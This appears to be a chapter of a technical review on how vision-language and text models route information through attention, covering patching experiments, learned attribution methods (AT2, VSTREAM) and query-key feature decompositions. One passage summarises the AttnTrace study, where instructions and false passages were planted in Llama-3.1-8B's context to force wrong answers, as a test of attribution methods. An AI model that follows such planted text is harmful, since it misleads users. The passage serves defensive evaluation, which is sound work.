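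Both studies included LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement, but the questions differed. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object. Zhang and colleagues used six types of question. Three offered a choice, such as "wood or metal?", and others asked the model to compare two objects. The only type that showed a slight direct read from the image used open questions, such as which part of the image a dog was in.

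Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2025), in *What's in the Image?*, reported evidence of both routes. They found that the tokens of an instruction such as "describe the image" store information about the image as a whole. They also found that, for details of particular objects, the words the model generates attend strongly to the matching image regions.

### Patching between two images

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, set out to resolve the disagreement with causal patching. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B. Each test used one question and two images that called for different answers, for example a circle and a square with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?". The procedure has four steps:

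1. Run the model on the square and save the vectors at every position.
2. Run it on the circle, with the same question.
3. During this run, replace the vectors of one group of tokens with the saved ones. The group is the image's tokens, the question's tokens or the final position.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "circle" towards "square".

Meng and colleagues used patching to study how models recall facts. They damaged the prompt with noise and then restored parts of it. Here both images are intact, and the model answers correctly about both before any patching. The patched run contains two conflicting sources of information, and the answer shows which one the model follows.

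The restoration score puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

Each P is the probability of the other image's answer, here "square". P_original comes from the run on the circle, P_other from the run on the square, and P_patched from the run on the circle with the replaced vectors. If these are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.65, the score is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

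Patching one layer at a time also shows by which layer other positions have received the information they use, as in the test that replaced "Italy" with "France".

### Different routes for different tasks

Salazar and colleagues compared three tasks: naming an object, giving its position in the image, and giving its position relative to another object. They used both simple coloured shapes and natural images. For natural images in the two spatial tasks, they made the second image by flipping the first horizontally, which swaps left and right.

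They then replaced the vectors of the question's tokens in every layer, so that these tokens carried information from one image while the image's tokens carried information from the other. The table shows how often the answer followed the question's tokens; in all other cases it followed the image's tokens.

| Task | Coloured shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
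| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

For object names, the model followed the image's tokens almost every time, and patching the question's tokens had no effect in any single layer. For relations, the decisive information started in the image's tokens, moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and then to the final position.

The route for positions depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a natural scene contains other objects, so the model may first have to work out which one the question is about. It doesn't have to do this for a single shape on a white background.

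The answer format could also change the route. These results come from prompts that ended with "Answer with a single word". When the prompt listed the possible answers instead, patching the question's tokens had a substantial effect on object naming in several layers. Accuracy was about the same with both formats, so the difference probably isn't due to difficulty. Rewording the question without changing the format didn't change the main route in any task. Two larger models from the same family, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, used the same main routes as the 4-billion-parameter model.

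### A blocked route with no loss of accuracy

Salazar and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the image in all layers, and accuracy on the coloured shapes stayed at 100%. On this task, then, the final position doesn't need to read object names directly from the image. The table shows the change in percentage points for each of three knockouts.

| Task and images | Accuracy | Accuracy without the image | Final position can't read image | Question can't read image | Final position can't read question |
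|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, shapes | 100.0% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation, shapes | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Position, shapes | 100.0% | 24.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural | 97.9% | 9.6% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relation, natural | 85.1% | 26.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Position, natural | 55.7% | 22.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Accuracy at naming objects in natural images even rose slightly, from 97.9% to 99.3%. The patching results suggest that direct reads do play a part in naming objects, although the knockout alone would lead a researcher to conclude that they don't. A knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, which can differ from what it does when the connection is available.

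In another experiment, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with ones saved from a normal run on the real image. The model named the right shape every time and the right object in 81.9% of natural images. The question's tokens must therefore already contain the object's identity in a normal run, although the answer doesn't follow them when the image is readable. This means the information for a backup route is in place before any knockout.

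Two measures of the same result also disagreed in this experiment. For a shape's position, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was only 0.08. The model's most likely reply was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the correct answer. Accuracy was still 100% because Salazar and colleagues compared only the four permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked highest among them.

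Backup routes work in the other direction too. On the coloured shapes, information about spatial relations normally passed through the question's tokens, but accuracy was still 89.5% when those tokens couldn't read the image. Blocking this route reduced accuracy much more on natural images, perhaps because crowded scenes are harder to interpret without that step.

The knockouts don't fully identify the backup route. Salazar and colleagues left unblocked the template tokens between the question and the final position, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They acknowledge that information from the question could pass through these tokens. But the tokens can also read the image, so they may have passed on information from it when the final position couldn't read it. This also makes the term "direct" less certain, because an answer that follows the image's tokens could have come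 through a template token. Blocking the image from the final position, the question and the template tokens together would test this, but the published knockouts cut only one connection at a time.

Earlier studies had found backup mechanisms in models that process only text. *The hydra effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, calls this self-repair. Salazar and colleagues summarise this work as showing that other components partly compensated when the main ones were disabled, but performance still suffered. By contrast, the vision-language models often kept their full accuracy. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since naming one of a few shapes on a white background is easy enough that a weaker route could succeed.

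### How far this resolves the disagreement

Salazar and colleagues argue that both earlier studies described real routes. LLaVA relied more on direct reads when asked to name an object, and more on the route through the question's tokens when given options or asked about relations. Zhang and colleagues saw a small effect when they blocked the final position from reading the image, but the model may still use this connection, since the information could have arrived through the question's tokens instead.

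But the explanation is less complete for LLaVA-1.5, the model both earlier studies used. When Salazar and colleagues patched LLaVA-1.5 7B, object naming again followed the image's tokens. In the knockouts, however, blocking the final position from attending to the image lowered accuracy on the coloured shapes by only 0.5 points. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered it by 75.5 points, to 24.5%, the same as with no image.

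Patching may have missed part of what the question's tokens do. The two images in a naming test show different shapes with the same colour in the same place, and patching can detect only information that differs between them. If the question's tokens pass the shape's location to the final position, replacing their vectors changes nothing, because the location is the same in both images. A knockout removes that information too, but it may also do separate damage by producing question vectors that later layers can't use.

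The results also don't explain why Neo and colleagues found a loss of a third when they stopped the final position from reading the object's patches, while hiding the whole image from it hardly mattered for the coloured shapes. One possible reason is that the final position could still read the rest of the photograph, such as the bed and the wall, and this information may have competed with the correct answer stored in the question's tokens. The photographs were also more complicated than the shapes, so the backup route may have been weaker.

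The restoration score can miss a contribution from the less important route that the logit difference would reveal. Suppose "circle" leads "square" by 10 logits, and replacing the question's vectors reduces the lead to 5. If no other token matters, the probability of "square" rises only from about 0.00005 to 0.007, so the restoration score is below 0.01 even though the lead has halved. A score near 0 for the question's tokens therefore shows that they don't decide the answer when the two sources conflict, but they may still contribute when the sources agree, as they do in normal use.

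Averages over several datasets can also hide effects. On questions about relations in natural images, blocking the final position's access to the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across five datasets, but by 9.6 points on one of them. On one dataset of object positions, the same block raised accuracy by 6.8 points in Qwen3-VL-4B and 13.6 points in InternVL3.5-4B. Direct reads may sometimes interfere with better information from the question's tokens. This possibility matters for methods that try to improve answers by increasing the final position's attention to the image, because they strengthen only the direct route.

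### Several images, sound and video

Knockouts in *Direct or Mediated?* and by Huynh and colleagues also suggested relays through text tokens, for questions about recordings and for irrelevant images. Patching might suggest that those models normally do something different.

Video adds another stage, because the model has to compare images with each other. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) fine-tuned a LLaVA model on videos, using eight frames of 144 tokens each. Attention knockouts showed that information passed from the video to the question's tokens and then to the final position. The questions in the main tests listed possible answers, and in Qwen3-VL-4B that format made object naming rely more on the question's tokens.

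Kim and colleagues then stopped the tokens of each frame from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 18.0 points for scene order, 44.8 for direction of movement and 60.8 for counting moving objects. In one example, the model's description changed from a sphere moving right to a sphere moving left. In the version of the model trained only on still images, blocking the same kind of connection had little effect on most tasks, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use it.

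They also tested whether the routes they had identified were enough on their own. When they switched off 58% of the attention connections but kept the important ones, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as before. The model can evidently answer through these routes alone, though the other connections may still contribute when they are available.

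## Finding which source a model used by weighting its heads

An attention knockout can test whether an answer depended on one sentence of a document, but each test takes another run of the model. Testing every sentence of a 100-sentence document this way takes 100 extra runs for each answer. Attention weights are available from the original run, but their average over all heads has been a reliable guide for some models and a poor one for others.

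Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combined the two approaches in a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2). They run knockouts on a set of training prompts to learn which heads' attention weights predict the effect of hiding text. For later prompts, they need only the weights. Their results are some of the strongest recent evidence that attention weights contain information about what influenced an answer.

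AT2 scores each source, meaning any piece of text that might have influenced the answer. A source can be a sentence in a supplied document or in the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

### From hidden text to one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a source influences an answer if removing it makes the answer less likely. The procedure has six steps:

1. Have the model answer 2,000 training prompts, and save every head's attention weights.
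2. For each prompt, draw 32 random sets of sources to hide. Each source has a 50% chance of being in a set.
3. Run the model with each set hidden, and record the probability of a sentence from the original answer.
4. Convert each probability p to ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value and suits a linear prediction better.
5. Find one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention to the readable sources correlates as closely as possible with the recorded values.
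6. For a new prompt, apply these coefficients to the attention weights from the normal run, without hiding anything.

The method hides a source by masking its tokens in all heads and layers. The coefficients were trained on single-token sources but also worked for whole sentences.

The score of a source s is

w(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s), with aₗₕ(s) = (1/|Y|) Σⱼ Σᵢ Aₗₕ(j, i)

Here Aₗₕ(j, i) is the attention weight that head h in layer l gives to source token i when the model generates answer token j. The sums run over all source tokens i and all answer tokens j, |Y| is the number of answer tokens, and θₗₕ is the head's learned coefficient. AT2 predicts the effect of hiding a set of sources by adding up the scores of the sources the model can still read.

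Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads, and then adjusts them. Because correlation ignores scale, a score of 3 means only that a source has about three times the effect of one that scores 1, not that the answer's log-probability would fall by 3.

### Two heads and three sentences

In this invented example, a model reads "The bakery opened in 1987. It has two ovens. It closed in 2011." The user asks when the bakery closed, and the model answers "It closed in 2011." The model has two heads, A and B, with learned coefficients of 10 and 1.

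| Sentence | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Plain average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opened in 1987 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 1.5 |
| 2, two ovens | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.6 |
| 3, closed in 2011 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 3.1 |

The score of sentence 3 is 10 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.10 = 3.1. Averaging ranks sentence 1 first because head B gives it so much attention.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the quality of such scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are hidden:

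top-k drop = ln P(answer, nothing hidden) − ln P(answer, top k hidden)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.05 without sentence 3 and 0.80 without sentence 1. With k = 1, we hide only the highest-scoring sentence. Under the learned scores, that is sentence 3, and the answer's log probability drops by ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. Under the plain average, it is sentence 1, and the drop is only ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12.

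The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests whether the scores also predict the effect of hiding other sets. It is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the measured values, which compares only their order. With no ties among m sets, it equals

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a set's two ranks. For four sets in the example:

| Readable sentences | Measured probability | Sum of learned scores | Sum of plain averages |
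|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 4.6 | 0.500 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3.1 | 0.200 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.375 |

The learned scores put the sets in the right order, so their LDS is 1. The plain averages rank the last set second instead of fourth, which moves two others down one place. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

### Comparison with averages, gradients and repeated deletion

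For supplied texts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three sets of questions about documents (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). For written reasoning, they tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on questions about short passages (DROP) and about opinions on world affairs (Global Opinions QA). They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS on 400 examples from each dataset, using both single tokens and sentences as sources.

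"Learning to Attribute with Attention" compares AT2 with plain averaging of attention across heads, with gradients, and with repeated deletion. Repeated deletion runs the model 32 to 256 times on the prompt under study, hiding a random set of sources each time, and fits a score for each source to the results. AT2 is meant to predict the same effects without these runs, so repeated deletion with many runs is roughly the best AT2 could do.

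AT2 consistently did better than averaging and gradients on both measures, and about as well as repeated deletion with many runs. The same was true for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did very badly. Coefficients from a general collection of prompts worked about as well as coefficients from the dataset under test.

Both measures depend on the effects of hiding text. AT2 was trained to predict those effects, while averages and gradients were not, so AT2's lead over them is weaker evidence than its match with repeated deletion, which is fitted to the same kind of data.

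Once trained, AT2 takes little computation. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it took less than half the time of one forward pass (a single run over the prompt and answer) and less than an eighth of the time of the backward pass that gradients require. Those times include recomputing the attention weights, which fast attention code doesn't store. Repeated deletion needed at least 32 forward passes for similar quality. But training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, so compared with using 32 passes per answer, it reduces total computation only after about 2,000 answers.

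Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts from HotpotQA, where each question requires information from two passages mixed with irrelevant ones. They let the model answer once, kept only the passages with the highest scores, and let it answer again. Across 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than those from the full prompt, and the gain was larger than with plain averaging or with repeated deletion limited to 32 runs. For this test, they had trained the coefficients on HotpotQA itself. The procedure also relies on the first answer having drawn on the right passages, because an irrelevant passage that misled the model would get a high score and stay in the prompt.

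### Why averaging hides the useful heads

One example in the paper is a report of an American football game between the Chargers and the Texans. Asked for Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model generated the second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended mostly to parts of the report that seem unrelated.

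Plain averaging gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 and repeated deletion with 256 runs both gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals. The head with the largest AT2 coefficient also attended to relevant tokens, although training used no information about which tokens people consider relevant. The researchers chose this single example and judged relevance themselves by looking at the weights.

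An average weights every head equally. In a model with 1,000 heads, one head that gives a sentence all of its attention raises that sentence's average by only 0.001. If the other heads give a different sentence just 0.002 more on average, the different sentence ends up with the higher average. Learned coefficients can make the one head count for more than all the others together, provided that head is useful across many prompts.

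The useful heads also differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B they are spread more evenly. A head in one model doesn't correspond to the head with the same number in another, so the coefficients must be trained separately for each model. Cohen-Wang's *AT2*, the page for the method's software package, offers separate coefficients for several popular models.

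### Regions of an image

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about an image. In their version, VSTREAM, the sources are regions of the image, such as an object or a block of text, and the targets are individual reasoning steps. They divided each image, usually into 16 to 128 regions, using features from a separate vision model, DINOv3. They then hid random sets of regions and learned one coefficient per head, again with 2,000 examples and 32 sets per example. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

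They tested four models on five kinds of task. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Plain average of heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient of the input | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance traced back through the layers (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Maps of internal activations (TAM) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
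| Learned coefficients (VSTREAM) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

A top-5 drop of 1.00 means that the probability of the reasoning step falls to about 37% of its original value. When plain averaging chooses the regions, the probability falls only to about 75%. In the other three models, learned coefficients had an LDS of 0.70, while averaging had 0.40 or 0.41. The main comparison doesn't include repeated deletion, so it doesn't show how close VSTREAM comes to that standard.

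Random scores probably have an LDS of 0.31 rather than 0 because the number of regions left readable varies. When more regions are readable, the sum of any positive scores goes up, and the probability of the text usually does too. If so, plain averaging is only 0.09 better than random scores, and learned coefficients are 0.41 better.

The coefficients depended more on the task than in the AT2 tests. When Kang and colleagues trained them on one kind of task and tested them on the same kind, the LDS was 0.70 to 0.74. On other kinds of task it was 0.53 to 0.65, still well above plain averaging. Training on a mixture of tasks restored full performance.

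VSTREAM also seems to work less well when the model is wrong, which is when a user would most want to investigate the answer. Its predictions matched the measured effects steadily in reasoning that led to a correct answer, but the match weakened after about 20% of the reasoning when the answer was incorrect, possibly because Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients only on examples with correct answers. They treat the weakening as an early warning of failure.

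The heatmaps can look more precise than the method is. VSTREAM gives each region one score, then spreads it over the region's patches according to DINOv3's attention. The detail within a region therefore comes from DINOv3, not from the model being studied.

### A test with planted passages

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with others, including AT2. They planted text in the material given to Llama-3.1-8B to make it produce a wrong answer. In some tests, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give that answer into a long document. In others, they put five false passages among those retrieved for a question. The table shows each method's precision, the share of its five highest-scoring pieces of text that had been planted.

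| Planted text | Dataset | Plain average | AT2 | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Instructions | NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Instructions | QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| False passages | Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| False passages | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| False passages | MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

AT2 was better than averaging at finding instructions but worse at finding false passages, even though the questions used with the false passages came from datasets on which AT2 had beaten averaging in its own evaluation. Wang and colleagues suggest two causes: the model's attention is dispersed over several planted texts, and the important heads differ between tasks. Dispersion alone can't easily explain the reversal, because it also affects plain averaging and both tests used five planted texts. The drop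 between tasks in VSTREAM makes the second cause more credible.

Passage length may also have affected the result. AT2's formula sums the attention to all of a source's tokens, while the plain average in this test divides by the number of tokens. This made no difference in the documents with planted instructions, where every piece of text had 100 words, but retrieved passages can vary in length, and a sum favours the longer ones.

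Precision also differs from the LDS because it counts all five planted passages as used, whether or not the model relied on them. If the model relied on only two, a method that correctly scored the other three low would lose precision.

### What a sum of scores can't express

AT2 adds up a separate score for each source, so it can't represent sources that matter only in combination. Suppose a measure of the answer's likelihood is 1 or 0, depending on which of two sentences the model can read:

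| Readable sentences | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, making the first sentence readable raises the average from 0.5 to 1 when both sentences state the same fact, and from 0 to 0.5 when the answer combines a fact from each. The best score for each sentence is 0.5 in both cases, so the scores don't show which case applies. Hiding the sentences one at a time would show it, because that would change nothing in the first case and remove the answer in the second. The distinction doesn't matter for shortening a HotpotQA prompt, since both necessary passages score high.

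AT2 also uses only the attention that goes directly from the answer to a source, so it can miss information that arrives through relay tokens. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model reasoning about a picture of an officer. The officer's cap was important evidence, but information about it reached the answer through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". A score for direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. A score that followed only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and one that added up all paths ranked it 2nd.

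Yuan and colleagues add up the paths with

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

where Wᵢⱼ is the direct contribution of token i to a later token j, W² covers paths with one token in between, and γ sets how much longer paths count. They didn't test AT2, and one picture can't show how often direct scores miss so much. But the example shows why a source with a low direct score may still have been important.

Attention also helps the model assign probabilities to every possible next word, not only the one it generates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. It would probably attend to evidence for both. If it then generates "cat", the evidence for "dog" may get a high score, although hiding that evidence would make "cat" more likely. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. For example, a sentence that the model misread can cause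 a wrong answer, and should then get a high score.

Finally, a head's attention can predict which sources influence the answer even if the head doesn't contribute to it. AT2 gives large coefficients to heads whose attention weights are high on sources that turn out to matter. The formula contains no value vectors, so a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream could still get a large coefficient if it attends to the right sentences. To find out whether head 4 in layer 19 helped Phi-3.5-mini report the field goals, a researcher would have to disable it and see whether the numbers changed.

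## Explaining why a head attends to a position

AT2's coefficients identify heads whose attention predicts what influenced an answer, but they don't show why those heads attend where they do. The attention score helps little because it is a single number, the dot product of a query and a key. A score of 3.4 could come from a match in meaning, grammar or something else.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic split such scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, into parts that people can interpret. Their group had already traced how one concept in a prompt influences another, but had treated the attention patterns as fixed. So when the model repeated a name from earlier in a prompt, the earlier work could show where it had copied the name from, but not why its heads had attended to that position.

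### Features

A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as "first name" or "correct answer". The vector at one position usually combines many features, each with its own strength. To extract them, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large learned collection:

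x = Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ + b + e

Here x is the residual stream at one position, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's strength at that position, which is 0 for most features. The vector b is the same at every position, and e is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so a label like "first name" is an interpretation and can be wrong.

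### Splitting a score into pairs

If we write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features and multiply out the dot product, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula as

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼsᵢⱼ + bias terms, with sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position and zⱼ that of feature j at the key position. The vector qᵢ is what one unit of feature i adds to the query, and kⱼ is what one unit of feature j adds to the key. The interaction strength sᵢⱼ depends only on the head's matrices and the two directions, so it is the same in every prompt. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for the errors, so that the parts add up to the whole score.

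In this invented example, the prompt is "Dr Lee called. Later, Dr" and a head attends from the last "Dr" to "Lee". Two features are active at each position, and the bias and error terms are zero.

| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | Interaction strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "title" (2) | "surname" (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "title" (2) | "short word" (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
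| "new sentence" (1) | "surname" (1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| "new sentence" (1) | "short word" (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.4 |

The pair "title" and "surname" contributes 3.0 of the total score of 3.4, or 88%. The head apparently attends to "Lee" because a title at the query position matches a surname at the key position. Other features can be strong without affecting the score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) likewise assumes that many of a token's features do not affect where a given head attends.

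The table explains the score but not the attention weight, because the softmax makes the weight depend on the scores of competing positions too. If the head can read only "Lee" and "called", "Lee" gets a weight of 0.73 when "called" scores 2.4, but only 0.27 when "called" scores 4.4. To explain the weight, we also need to know why "called" scored high or low.

Some terms add the same amount to every position's score, so they can't explain why a head prefers one position over another. In plain attention, the product of a query feature and the constant b on the key side is one of these terms. But the product of the constant on the query side and a key feature makes the head prefer positions with that feature, whatever the query.

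Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score. But they have no automatic way to find which of the score-lowering pairs mattered, so someone has to look through them.

### Why the model repeats "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues decided which heads to examine by calculating how much each head contributed to a link between a feature at one position and a feature at another in the next layer. This contribution, the head loading, is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and a factor for how well the head's value and output matrices turn one feature into the other.

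One prompt begins with a sentence about visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". The model continues it with "Sally". A small set of heads carried the name from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads' attention scores seemed to combine a match for any name with a match for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Knocking out the same connection would have shown that the model needed to read "Sally", but this intervention also shows which property of "Sally" the heads were responding to.

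The token "Sally" doesn't by itself indicate an aunt, so this information had to come from the word before it. In other heads, "first name" features at "Sally" matched features at the first "Aunt" that represent a title before a name. These heads brought the information to "Sally", where the later heads could use it.

A head can also attend to a position for several independent reasons. When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the end of the prompt matched features for "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little.

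### Checking the colour of a banana

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes". If "yellow" is replaced with "red", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

Two groups of heads attended from the colour to "banana". In the concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. These heads passed on a feature for plausible properties, which led to the answer "Yes". In the discordance heads, these effects were reversed, and the heads passed on a feature for discordant statements, which led to "No".

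The researchers then kept the yellow prompt but, only in the queries of these heads, weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Changing the scaled output of even one of these heads could reverse the answer. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

A heatmap of attention averaged over both groups of heads could look much the same for "yellow" and "red", since one group attends to "banana" whenever the other doesn't. The heatmap would show that the model had connected the colour with the banana, but not whether the model had found a match.

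### Unexplained parts and shared work

The third example shows a limit of the method. The model chose "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. A later paper, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), reports that the main pair for one of the heads involved was "about to answer a multiple-choice question" at the end of the prompt and "correct answer" at the option. The constant part of the query also matched "correct answer", so such heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts.

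Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by weakening the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C, and they report that the results supported it. This still leaves open how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war. They couldn't trace the route between positions any further because much of the relevant input was in the error terms.

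The researchers also had to alter many heads, roughly 3 to 10% of them for "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head compensates, as in the self-repair found in other models. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. An explanation of one head's score can therefore be correct even if the model would give the same answer without that head.

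The features also don't capture the effect of position. If a prompt mentions several aunts, for example, the model should probably attend to the most recent one. With rotary encoding, the interaction between two features depends partly on the distance between their positions, so a single interaction strength for each pair isn't enough.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried to reduce the number of heads that share a task. They trained existing models further with a penalty on every attention connection, while holding the prediction loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. After this training, up to four times fewer heads accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the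 right answer.

Those heads are easier to explain, but the extra training may have changed how the model reaches its answers. If the new GPT-2 reaches an answer by a simple route, that is evidence that such a route can work, but only weak evidence that the original GPT-2 used it.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues labelled heads by how the heads behaved in one prompt and didn't expect the labels to hold in general. Luger and colleagues examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of text and found that the narrow labels often didn't hold.

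None of the texts that most activated the answer-selection head contained a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

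Researchers already knew that one early head helped measure the length of lines, but they found that it had three unrelated behaviours. It attends from a line break to an earlier one, from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from the end of a split year to its first digit ("776" to "1" in 1776). The feature pairs for individual years suggested that the year behaviour held for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A correct breakdown of one attention score therefore doesn't give a rule that predicts the head's scores on other inputs.

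A third head seemed to attend to the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The results were less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The largest contribution came from an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a "Zambia" feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

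With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. That is well above 0.08, as the explanation predicts, but far below 0.87, so something else about Ivory Coast must have contributed. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head.

### Looking for a chosen feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split scores without a sparse autoencoder. They start from a property they want to test and compare keys that match the query in that property with keys that don't:

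ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, qkᵀ is the table of all products of their entries, and E is the average over many prompts. If the two groups of keys are otherwise alike, the difference isolates the directions through which this property affects the score.

Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B were given prompts that placed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A head could find the box through the word "jam" or through the jam's place in the list. An object's place in the list usually took up only two or three dimensions of the query-key space, compared with nine or ten for its identity.

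Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. They also divided each score into a part for order, a part for the object and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, an error that might not have been visible in the final attention weights.

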